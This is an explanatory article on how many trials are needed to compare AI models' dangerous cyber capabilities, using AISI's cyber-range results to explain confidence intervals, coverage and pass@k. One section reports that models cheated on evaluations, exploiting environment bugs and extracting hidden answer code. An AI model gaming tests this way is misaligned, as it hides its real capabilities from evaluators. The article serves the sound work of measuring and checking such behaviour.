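# How many trials a comparison of frontier AI capabilities needs

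## The test results in question and how few attempts lie behind them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether, or how often, an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a company's network. Developers and government bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), run these tests on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. The results influence whether a developer releases a model, with what safeguards, and to whom. Many of the tests are now long tasks that a model works through alone. Each run is slow and expensive, so evaluators often give a model only five to twelve attempts at a task and get a result such as three successes in ten. People then conclude from that result that one model is more capable than another, that the two are equally capable, or that a model is safe. Each of these conclusions needs a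 different amount of evidence.

### What an attempt is

In these tests the model works as an agent. A program gives it a goal and a computer to work from. The model writes a command, the program runs it and returns the output, and the model reads the output and writes the next command. This continues until the model reaches the goal or uses up its budget, which evaluators count in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. An attempt is one complete, independent run.

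AISI's most demanding tests of hacking ability are cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which an agent must carry out an attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, is a corporate network that takes 32 steps to capture. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to capture it. Another range, Cooling Tower, requires a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which AISI describes in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. Both networks are small and poorly defended, and the agent starts with a foothold inside.

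Zero Energy, the range AISI reported on in December 2026, is harder. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the range has stronger security controls and that its builders planted no route for the attacker to find. The agent had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the Administrator account in the research part of the network. It received only that objective, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

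A goal like this suits pass-or-fail scoring because the agent either recovers the hash or doesn't, and nobody has to judge how good the attack was. The score also reflects what people worry about, since an attack that stalls two-thirds of the way through does not give the attacker control of the network.

Pass-or-fail scoring discards information about partial progress. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps of The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and it averaged 22 steps across the ten. The seven failed attempts must therefore have averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than the 16 averaged by Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6, which never finished. Pass-or-fail scoring turns this modest difference in progress into three successes against none. Step counts preserve more detail, but the 32 steps in one attempt can't be treated as 32 separate measurements,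 because steps differ in difficulty and each depends on the ones before it.

Two attempts by the same model at the same task can end differently. A language model usually picks each token partly at random, and over a long task a small early difference can change what the agent does later. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate business software, reports the widest variation on complex tasks spanning several applications, where attempts have more chances to diverge.

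*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured the effect in 60,000 runs by three models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which single run per task the researchers counted. Some variation remained even at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness from the choice of tokens. Those scores average over hundreds of tasks, which smooths out much of the luck, but a cyber range is a single task, so the luck of one attempt can decide the whole result.

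### Why evaluators run so few

AISI allowed each attempt at The Last Ones up to 100 million tokens, so ten attempts can use a billion. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a much lower limit for tracking progress on shorter hacking problems: 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the limit for one attempt at The Last Ones.

Such budgets limited the number of attempts in the April results. For three older models (Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex), AISI averaged 15 attempts up to 10 million tokens and only 5 up to 100 million. Models also get further with more tokens. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes the gain as log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in tokens adds roughly the same amount of progress, and reports no plateau. An evaluator with a fixed supply of tokens therefore has to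 choose between many short attempts, which understate what a model can do, and a few long ones, which leave its success rate uncertain.

Zorz reports that the median attempt on Zero Energy by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. The older GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and cost a median of $429. A hundred attempts at $168 each would cost $16,800, which a national institute could presumably afford.

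Time looks like the tighter limit. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra for four days, from 10 to 13 November, shortly before the model's release (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Twelve attempts of that length do not fit into four days one after another, so AISI must have run some of them at the same time, presumably on separate copies of the network. A hundred consecutive attempts at GPT-6 Astra's median pace would take almost six months, longer than the five months AISI spent building the range.

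### The published counts

AISI's results on the three ranges in 2026 were as follows.

| Range | Model | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, report of May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 0, number of attempts not stated |
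| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | 12 of 12 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra, December 2026 | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol, December 2026 | 0, number of attempts unknown |

AISI received a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview after its April report, so the results of 3 out of 10 and 6 out of 10 on The Last Ones come from two versions of the model with the same name.

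The two entries for GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, are harder to explain. AISI first reported 2 successes in 10 attempts and then, in May, 3 in 10. The later report doesn't mention the earlier figure or explain the change. AISI may have run ten new attempts, rescored an attempt or tested a different version. How to interpret the figures depends on which it did. For example, if it ran ten new attempts under the same conditions, the proper count would be 5 of 20.

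Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports 12 attempts for GPT-6.2 Astra but 11 for GPT-6 Astra, because an unrelated infrastructure fault cut its twelfth short. Leaving that attempt out is fair if the fault had nothing to do with how the agent was doing. Counting it as a failure would change GPT-6 Astra's result from 11 of 11 to 11 of 12.

Thesis9 reports that OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but not how many attempts it had. The summary that opens AISI's announcement also omits the number. AISI likewise gave no count for Mythos Preview's first result on Cooling Tower, writing only that the model could not complete the range. Without the number of attempts, readers cannot tell whether a model failed three times or thirty, which would be very different findings.

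Each success count also applies only to the model, budget, prompts and network tested. On Zero Energy, AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network ran automated protection software, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders and responding. A misconfigured router let the agents reach internal services without the attacks that should have been necessary. Thesis9 adds AISI's remark that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

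### How the press read them

When AISI first published GPT-5.5's results, the model had succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones, against 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* described GPT-5.5 as "nearly as good" at finding and exploiting software bugs. The Decoder went further with its headline, *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, and described the two models as "on par" in the text. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the OpenAI model "comparable" in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026).

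These writers also had AISI's results for both models on a suite of 95 capture-the-flag tasks, self-contained puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. On the hardest tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%. The Decoder pointed out that this gap is within the margin of error, but gave no such warning about the range counts, which come from ten attempts per model at a single task.

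In May, with the newer checkpoint, the comparison became 6 of 10 for Mythos Preview against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Those counts could be reported as showing that Mythos was twice as good, though the earlier counts, from the same number of attempts, had suggested that the two models were equal. The two claims don't strictly contradict each other, because the checkpoint had changed in between. But neither pair of counts is enough to establish its claim.

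The error in coverage of Zero Energy was simpler. The "five hours" in Constantin's headline refers to the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median of 15.4 hours appears further down in the article. The best of several attempts is a poor summary of all of them, and it tends to improve as the number of attempts grows.

### What chance does to a small count

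Coin tosses illustrate the difficulty. If heads counts as success, a fair coin has a success probability of 50%, and about half the tosses in a very long series come up heads. In ten tosses, the share of heads may be quite different. Of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of ten tosses, only 252, less than a quarter, contain exactly five heads. Three heads or fewer turn up in 17% of such series, so seeing three heads in ten tosses is weak evidence that a coin is biased.

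Evaluators want to know the success probability, which is the share of attempts that would succeed in the long run under the same conditions. They see only the pass rate, which is the share that succeeded in the series they ran. The pass rate varies around the success probability from one series to the next, and this is called sampling variation.

The binomial formula gives the size of the scatter for any success probability. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of exactly k successes in n attempts is

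P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here p^k is the chance that k particular attempts all succeed, and (1 − p)^(n − k) is the chance that the rest all fail. C(n, k), which equals n! / (k! (n − k)!), is the number of ways to choose which k of the n attempts succeed.

A model with exactly a 30% chance of success per attempt on a range will succeed three times in ten attempts 27% of the time, twice 23% of the time and four times 20% of the time. About once in 35 series of ten attempts, it will not succeed at all. If two identical models with this success rate each make ten attempts, one will appear to be ahead in 81% of comparisons.

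The formula holds if p is the same in every attempt and no attempt affects another. Both assumptions are reasonable for one model working at one task, with one budget, on a network that the evaluators reset each time. They fail when someone combines attempts at tasks of different difficulty. A flaw present in every attempt, such as the misconfigured router, doesn't invalidate the formula, but it changes the p that the attempts measure.

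Statisticians reason backwards from a count to the success probability with the help of three ideas, and the coin serves for all of them.

A confidence interval is a range of values for the success probability, computed from the number of successes. The usual level is 95%. If many evaluators each made ten attempts with the same model and computed an interval by a sound method, at least about 95% of their intervals would contain the true value. For three successes in ten, the exact method gives 7% to 65%. The 95% describes how often the method produces an interval containing the true value, not the probability that the true value lies between 7% and 65%.

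A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if a given hypothesis, such as that a coin is fair, were true. Eight heads in ten tosses have a p-value of 11%, because a fair coin gives at least eight heads or at least eight tails that often. Nine heads have a p-value of 2%. By a common convention, researchers reject the hypothesis when the p-value is below 5%, so they would call the coin unfair after nine heads and withhold judgement after eight. Eight heads are no evidence that the coin is fair, and a p-value is not the probability that the hypothesis is true.

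Power is the chance that a test detects a difference of a given size when the difference is real. Suppose the coin is bent and lands heads 70% of the time. With ten tosses, a test at the 5% level has only a 15% chance of detecting this. The other 85% of the time, the researcher finds "no significant difference" from a fair coin, even though the difference is large. It takes about fifty tosses to reach roughly 80% power, which researchers commonly treat as adequate.

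Halving the size of the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, cites a power analysis for SWE-bench Verified in which a gain of 2 percentage points takes about 9 runs to detect and a gain of 1 point about 36. Each run covers all 500 tasks, so detecting even the 2-point gain takes about 4,500 attempts per model. Ten attempts on a cyber range is far fewer, although nobody needs to detect a 2-point difference between models there.

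### Five claims that a count may have to support

People use counts like AISI's to back five different claims. Each is a statement about success probabilities under the conditions of the test.

1. The model can do it. Its success probability is above zero. AISI made this claim in April when it named Mythos Preview as the first model to solve The Last Ones from start to finish.
2. The model does it this often. Its success probability is close to a stated figure, as when a reader turns 3 of 10 into "it works 30% of the time".
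3. It does it more often than another model. AISI wrote that the newer Mythos checkpoint "delivered stronger cyber results than the previous version", and 6 of 10 against 3 of 10 was part of the evidence.
4. It does it as often as another model. The two success probabilities differ by too little to matter, which presupposes that someone has decided how much would matter. "Matches" and "on par" are claims of this kind.
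5. The model cannot do it. Its success probability is zero, or low enough to ignore. A reader who takes GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy as a sign of safety is relying on this claim, with an unknown number of attempts behind it.

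## How precisely a few attempts measure one model's pass rate

Claude Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, a pass rate of 30%, which is also the natural estimate of its success probability. The margin of error around that estimate depends mainly on the number of attempts and, to a smaller degree, on the method used to calculate it. Four methods are common, and all make the same two assumptions as the binomial formula.

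### Four intervals for three successes in ten

Introductory statistics courses teach the normal approximation, or Wald interval. In series of n attempts, pass rates scatter around the success probability p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For large n the scatter follows the bell-shaped normal curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. Nobody knows p, so the method puts the pass rate in its place:

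pass rate ± 1.96 × √(pass rate × (1 − pass rate) / n)

For 3 of 10 the square root is 0.145, and the interval is 30% plus or minus 28 points, or about 2% to 58%. AI researchers often call this a CLT interval, after the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal curve for large samples, but ten attempts are not a large sample. The interval is also symmetrical, although 30% is closer to 0% than to 100%.

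The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934, uses the binomial formula itself. Its lower limit L is the success probability at which a result as high as the observed one would be rare, and its upper limit U is the one at which a result as low would be rare:

P(3 or more successes, if p = L) = 2.5%

P(3 or fewer successes, if p = U) = 2.5%

The solutions are 6.7% and 65.2%. A model with a success probability of 6.7% would succeed three or more times in only one series of ten in forty. Solving such equations by hand is tedious, but the limits are also quantiles of Beta distributions, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, gives them for x successes in n attempts as

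L = the 2.5% quantile of Beta(x, n − x + 1)

U = the 97.5% quantile of Beta(x + 1, n − x)

This works because the chance of at least x successes in n attempts, each with success probability p, equals the area to the left of p under the Beta(x, n − x + 1) curve. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the curves are Beta(3, 8) and Beta(4, 7), and a spreadsheet's inverse Beta function returns 7% and 65%.

Wilson's interval, from 1927, keeps the normal curve but does not replace p by the pass rate. It collects every value of p that satisfies

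|pass rate − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p. With z = 1.96, its two solutions are

(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)

For 3 passes in 10 attempts, this gives 35.6% plus or minus 24.8 points, or 11% to 60%. Because z² is close to 4, the centre is roughly the pass rate after adding two imaginary passes and two imaginary failures, here 5 of 14. The addition pulls the interval towards 50%.

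A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the analyst believes before the test. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all success probabilities as equally plausible. After x successes in n attempts it becomes Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1), so 3 of 10 gives Beta(4, 8), whose middle 95% runs from 11% to 61%. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), is another common choice and gives 9% to 61%. An analyst who accepts the prior can say that the success probability has a 95% chance of lying in the interval, a claim the other three methods don't support.

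Thulin points out that the Bayesian and exact intervals are more closely related than their definitions suggest. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the exact lower limit equals the uniform-prior Bayesian lower limit for 2 of 9 (one success removed), and the exact upper limit equals the Bayesian upper limit for 3 of 9 (one failure removed).

### When every attempt succeeds

The normal approximation fails for GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts on Zero Energy. The observed pass rate is 1, so the formula multiplies by 1 − 1 = 0 and gives an interval from 100% to 100%, as it would after a single successful attempt. If every attempt fails, the interval runs from 0% to 0%, so by this formula one failed attempt would be enough to prove that a model is harmless.

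This happens with real results. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, calculated intervals for models on a 20-question test of tool use. Some normal intervals had zero width and others extended past 100%.

The exact interval has an upper limit of 100% and a lower limit L that solves L^12 = 0.025, which gives 73.5%. Astra's perfect record is therefore compatible with a model that fails one attempt in four.

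| Method | 3 of 10 | 12 of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 2% to 58% | 100% to 100% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 7% to 65% | 74% to 100% |
| Wilson | 11% to 60% | 76% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 11% to 61% | 75% to 99.8% |

For 12 passes in 12 attempts, all the methods except the normal approximation give nearly the same interval. How an evaluator scores a doubtful attempt can matter more than which of these methods they use. GPT-6 Astra passed 11 of 11 attempts, which gives an exact interval of 72% to 100%. Counting its interrupted twelfth attempt as a failure would change the interval to 62% to 99.8%. That scoring decision moves the lower limit by ten points, while switching from the exact to the Wilson method moves it by two or three.

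AISI's other counts on The Last Ones give wider intervals. The exact interval is 3% to 56% for GPT-5.5's first result, 2 of 10, and 26% to 88% for the newer Mythos checkpoint's 6 of 10. Both intervals are too wide to conclude more than that the model sometimes succeeds. Determining whether two models differ requires a separate test of the difference.

### How many attempts a narrower interval takes

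The next table holds the pass rate at 30% and increases the number of attempts. Widths are in percentage points.

| Result | Exact interval | Exact width | Wilson width | Normal width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | 59 | 50 | 57 |
| 9 of 30 | 15% to 49% | 35 | 31 | 33 |
| 30 of 100 | 21% to 40% | 19 | 18 | 18 |
| 90 of 300 | 25% to 36% | 11 | 10 | 10 |

In the normal formula, the interval's width is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes exactly four times as many attempts. The other intervals follow this rule approximately. For example, 12 successes in 40 attempts give an exact interval of 17% to 47%, about half as wide as the interval for 3 in 10. At this pass rate, going from 10 attempts to 30 narrows the interval by 24 points, while going from 100 to 300 narrows it by only 8.

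An evaluator can turn this around and ask how many attempts a given precision requires. Thulin derives a formula for the exact interval, where d is the desired average width, p is a guess at the success probability and q = 1 − p:

n = (2z²pq + 2z√(z²p²q² + dpq) + d) / d²

With a guessed pass rate of 30%, an interval 40 points wide takes 25 attempts, one 20 points wide takes 91, and one 10 points wide takes 343. A guess of 50% is the cautious choice because it gives the largest number of attempts, 106 instead of 91 for a width of 20 points. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per attempt on Zero Energy, 91 attempts would cost about $15,000 and 343 about $58,000. Running 343 attempts would support a claim such as "between 25% and 35%", but few decisions about a dangerous capability depend on that much precision. Running 91 would at least separate a model that succeeds a third of the time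 from one that succeeds in most attempts.

### Checking whether the intervals work

A method's coverage is the share of series of attempts in which its interval contains the true success probability. For a 95% interval, this should be 95%. Only a calculation or simulation that assumes a true probability can check this, since nobody knows it in a real test.

The calculation is short for ten attempts because there are only eleven possible results, each with its own interval. If the true success probability is 30%, the normal interval contains it when the model succeeds two to six times, which happens in 84% of series of ten attempts. The Wilson and uniform-prior intervals both contain it for one to five successes, or 92% of series. The exact interval contains it for zero to six successes, or 99% of series.

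If the true success probability is 10%, the normal method's coverage drops to 65%, because more than a third of series have no successes and each of those produces the zero-width interval at 0%.

Bowyer and colleagues measured coverage across 100 success probabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1. For each probability, they simulated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100), or 80,000 sets in all, and calculated intervals for every set at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%. Repeating the experiment five times with different random seeds changed the measured coverages by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

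Normal intervals contained the true value less often than they should at every size, especially for the smallest sets. Even with 100 results, the 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed results, also fell short. If all 12 of 12 attempts succeed, it can only draw successes, so its interval has zero width, like the normal interval. Wilson's interval and the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior came close to their stated levels at all four sizes. The exact interval contained the true value more often than its stated level, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval instead.

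Their simulation slightly favors the Bayesian method because they drew the true values from the uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior. They also tried other distributions, such as one concentrated at high success rates. The mismatched prior then tended to make the Bayesian intervals too wide for small sets, but this problem shrank as the sets grew.

A larger comparison came with evalstats, a software package for analysing AI evaluations. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated samples of up to 100 pass-or-fail results at twelve success probabilities from 2% to 98%, with 2,000 repetitions for each combination of probability and sample size. Arawjo also drew small samples from large sets of real benchmark results and checked whether the intervals contained the score on the full set.

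| Method | Average coverage | Coverage at n = 15 | Lowest coverage | Average width | Coverage on real results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 82.6% | 69.1% | 16.6% | 18 points | 90.6% |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 95.6% | 90.8% | 21 points | 95.8% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 95.6% | 96.3% | 89.0% | 20 points | 95.6% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 94.9% | 96.7% | 81.0% | 21 points | 95.9% |
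| Exact | 97.6% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 23 points | 97.5% |

The normal approximation's coverage improved with sample size but was still only 91.3% at 100 results. Its lowest coverage, under 17%, is what one would expect from a small sample when the success probability is 2% or 98%, because most such samples are all failures or all successes.

Arawjo recommends Wilson's interval for pass-or-fail results, but the exact interval did almost as well on the study's interval score. This score is the interval's width plus a penalty if the interval misses the true value, so lower is better. Wilson's interval scored 0.244, the exact interval 0.248, and the normal approximation 0.441.

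Wilson's lowest coverage would also have fallen below 90.8% if the simulation had included success probabilities under 2%, such as 1.7%. With ten attempts at that probability, a single success gives a Wilson interval that begins at 1.8%, just above the true value, and more successes push it higher. The interval therefore contains the true value only when there are no successes, which happens in 84% of series.

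The evalstats package does not report statistics for fewer than 15 results, which would exclude every count that AISI published for its ranges. The exact interval does not need this minimum, because its coverage guarantee holds at any sample size. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Garthwaite, Moustafa and Elfadaly, 2021) tabulates coverage for eight trials. Its figures imply average coverage of 73% for the normal interval, 95% for the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals, and 99% for the exact interval. The exact interval averages 56 percentage points in width, compared with 47 for the Wilson interval.

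### The dispute over "exact" intervals

*Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) explains that the interval is called "exact" because it uses the exact binomial distribution, not because its coverage is exactly 95%. Its coverage is at least 95% for every possible success probability. Ten attempts allow only eleven possible intervals, so coverage jumps up and down as the true probability changes, and a method that never drops below 95% must have coverage above 95% almost everywhere.

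Critics consider this wasteful. In *Approximate Is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, Agresti and Coull (1998) accept coverage that is sometimes a little below 95% in return for shorter intervals. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, mainly criticized the normal approximation, whose coverage they found erratic even when the textbook conditions for using it are met. They preferred the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for small samples. The critics take "95%" to mean the average coverage over the success probabilities that an analyst might meet. The Wilson interval does very well by that standard. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) puts its mean coverage at 95.3% for samples of 20.

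*Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (2021) also favours Wilson for most practical purposes, but calls the exact interval the correct choice when caution is essential. It objects to Bayesian intervals because they have zero coverage in some cases. For example, the uniform-prior interval for 12 of 12 stops at 99.8%, so if a model's true pass rate were 100%, the interval would always miss it.

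Garthwaite and colleagues compared seven methods and found that only the exact interval, Clopper–Pearson, strictly meets the definition of a confidence interval. The coverage of the others falls below the stated level for some success probabilities. Thulin adds that repeated pass-or-fail trials often follow the binomial distribution closely enough for an exact coverage guarantee to be meaningful, whereas most statistical models only approximate the process that produced the data. Some regulators require exact intervals for this reason.

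Larger samples don't fully fix the approximate methods either. Thulin found that, for success probabilities between 1% and 99%, the lowest coverage with 250 trials was about 88% for Jeffreys and 93% for Wilson. Neither minimum rose above 94% even with 2,000 trials. These minimums usually occur near 0% or 100%, so an analyst who only cares about values in the middle can ignore them, but results on dangerous tasks often lie near one end.

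Thulin also found that the guarantee makes the exact interval about 1/n wider on average than Wilson's or Jeffreys', whatever the success probability. That is ten percentage points at 10 attempts and one at 100. The choice of interval therefore matters most at the sample sizes that evaluators of frontier models use, but even there it changes the width by ten points out of fifty or sixty.

One compromise is the mid-p interval, which is calculated like the Clopper–Pearson interval but counts only half the probability of the observed result. For 3 passes in 10 attempts, it runs from 8% to 62%. Garthwaite and colleagues prove that no method of its general type has one-sided coverage closer to the stated level. Its coverage sometimes falls below that level, however, so it lacks the Clopper–Pearson guarantee.

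### Choosing an interval for a safety claim

The critics' argument from averages suits an organisation that tracks many models on many tasks. If it publishes hundreds of intervals and about 95% of them contain the true pass rate, occasional low coverage for one model does little harm, and narrower intervals make the charts more useful. Wilson's interval is a good default for such an organisation. A Bayesian interval suits a decision-maker who wants a direct probability statement about the pass rate and will defend the prior in public.

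Good coverage averaged over all possible success probabilities isn't enough for deciding whether to release a particular model, because coverage may be poor at that model's actual probability. Someone who relies on the result as a bound should use the exact interval, which may be wider than necessary but whose error rate never exceeds the stated one.

Such a claim usually needs only one limit. A developer who wants to show that a model rarely succeeds needs only an upper limit, and an agency that wants to warn that a model often succeeds needs only a lower one. A one-sided limit puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side instead of splitting it between two, so it lies closer to the observed pass rate. For 3 passes in 10 attempts, the exact one-sided statement is either "at most 61%" or "at least 9%", while the two-sided interval runs from 7% to 65%. For 12 passes in 12 attempts, the lower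 limit rises from 74% to 78%.

The evaluator has to choose between an upper and a lower limit before seeing the results. Reporting both one-sided 95% limits gives a 90% interval, so calling it a 95% interval would understate the risk of error.

The method used to calculate a confidence limit can change a one-sided decision. Suppose a developer accepts a model only if ten attempts show, with 95% confidence, that its success probability is below 50%. A model that succeeds twice fails this test under the exact method, which gives an upper limit of 50.7%, but passes under Wilson's method, which gives 46%.

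Wilson's method allows up to two successes. A model at exactly 50% would get two or fewer in 5.5% of series, slightly above the 5% limit on wrongly accepting such a model. The exact method allows at most one success, which happens in 1.1% of series, so it is stricter than the policy requires. It therefore also passes fewer models that should pass. A model with a true success probability of 20% passes the exact test in 38% of series and Wilson's in 68%.

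The critics have a fair point in that example, but their case is weaker at low pass rates, where most safety claims are made. After no successes in ten attempts, Wilson's one-sided upper limit is 21%, yet a model with a 22% chance of success would fail all ten attempts 8% of the time. Thulin excluded the one-sided Wilson and normal limits from the comparison because they perform poorly. The exact method is the better choice for an upper limit on a dangerous capability, and an evaluator who finds that limit too high to be useful needs more attempts.

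## What one success proves and what no success leaves open

One success would have been enough to support AISI's claim in April that Claude Mythos Preview can solve The Last Ones, because a model that has done something once can do it, at least under the conditions of that attempt. The other attempts help estimate how often the model succeeds. After one success in ten attempts, for example, the exact 95% interval for the success probability runs from 0.3% to 45%.

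### Checking that the success is real

A model can also pass a test by cheating. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, says a model cheats when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI found models cheating on cyber tests without being prompted to, in 7.8% of Mythos Preview's runs and 14.1% of GPT-5.4's (67 of 475).

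A wrongly recorded success distorts a claim that a model can do a task more than it distorts the model's average pass rate. One such error in a hundred attempts changes the pass rate by only one percentage point, but it can make a model that never succeeded appear able to do the task. This error becomes more likely as the number of attempts grows. If a scoring system wrongly records a success in 1% of attempts, a model that cannot do the task will appear to have done it at least once in 63% of 100-attempt series.

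*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measures the strength of evidence from a test by how much it multiplies the odds that a model has an ability. If a test produces false successes with probability ε, a reproduced success multiplies the odds by 1/ε, or 100 when ε is 1%. This assumes that a capable model would almost certainly succeed. If it would succeed in only 5% of attempts, a single recorded success multiplies the odds by about six. Evaluators who see one success in a long series should therefore read the record of that attempt closely and try to reproduce the success.

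### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures separate ability from reliability. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. For a single task with success probability p and independent attempts,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

With one attempt, pass@k and pass^k both equal p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. With more attempts, pass@k rises towards 100% and pass^k falls towards zero, unless p is exactly 0% or 100%.

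Since nobody knows p, evaluators estimate both measures from a finished series. If x of n attempts succeeded, they can ask what would happen if they drew k of those n attempts at random. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, which credits the measures to Chen (2021) and to Yao and colleagues (2025), gives the estimators. For one task they are

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − x, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(x, k) / C(n, k)

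C(n − x, k) counts the draws that contain only failures, and C(x, k) counts those that contain only successes. For a benchmark of many tasks, the evaluator averages the results over the tasks.

For example, Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in April. There are 120 ways to draw three of the ten attempts. In 35 of them, all three are failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 35/120, or 71%. Only one draw contains all three successes, so pass^3 is 1/120, or 0.8%.

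| Result on The Last Ones | Measure | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | pass@k | 30% | 53% | 71% | 92% |
| 3 of 10 | pass^k | 30% | 7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 6 of 10 | pass@k | 60% | 87% | 97% | 100% |
| 6 of 10 | pass^k | 60% | 33% | 17% | 2% |

Putting the 30% pass rate straight into the formula for pass@3 gives 66%, compared with 71% from the estimator based on draws. On average, that estimator is right and the shortcut is too low. Both are imprecise when the series is short. The exact interval for 3 in 10 corresponds to a pass@3 of 19% to 96%, and the 100% in the table appears only because a series with four failures has no draw of five failures.

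On a benchmark with many tasks, the gap between the measures also depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* ran a coding agent based on DeepSWE-preview ten times on each task in SWE-bench Verified. Its pass@1 was 34.4%, its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%. If the agent's chance of success had been 34.4% on every task, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 only 0.5%. The agent must therefore have solved some tasks almost every time and others hardly ever, and retrying helps little with either kind.

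### What "at least once" leaves out

Some published pass@k results don't state k. Irregular, a company that tests models' offensive cyber skills, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 20 of 22 "Atomic" challenges, hacking tasks with a narrow scope, at least once. Irregular does not state how many attempts it ran per challenge. The number of challenges solved at least once can rise but not fall as attempts are added. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt, it has a 41% chance of solving it at least once in 5 attempts, 65% in 10 and 88% in 20.

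Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that two older models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, each solved all 22 Atomic challenges at least once, which would put both ahead of GPT-6 Astra on that measure. But Astra had higher average success rates than Sol. It averaged 100% on both network attacks and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 94% and 85% for Sol in the same report. On evasion, which means avoiding detection, Astra averaged 52% and Sol 51%.

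Because Astra never failed in the other two domains, its two unsolved challenges must both be evasion challenges. Sol may have solved them through luck or because it had more attempts. Sol's three averages in the earlier report were 98%, 91% and 56%, so the test may also have changed.

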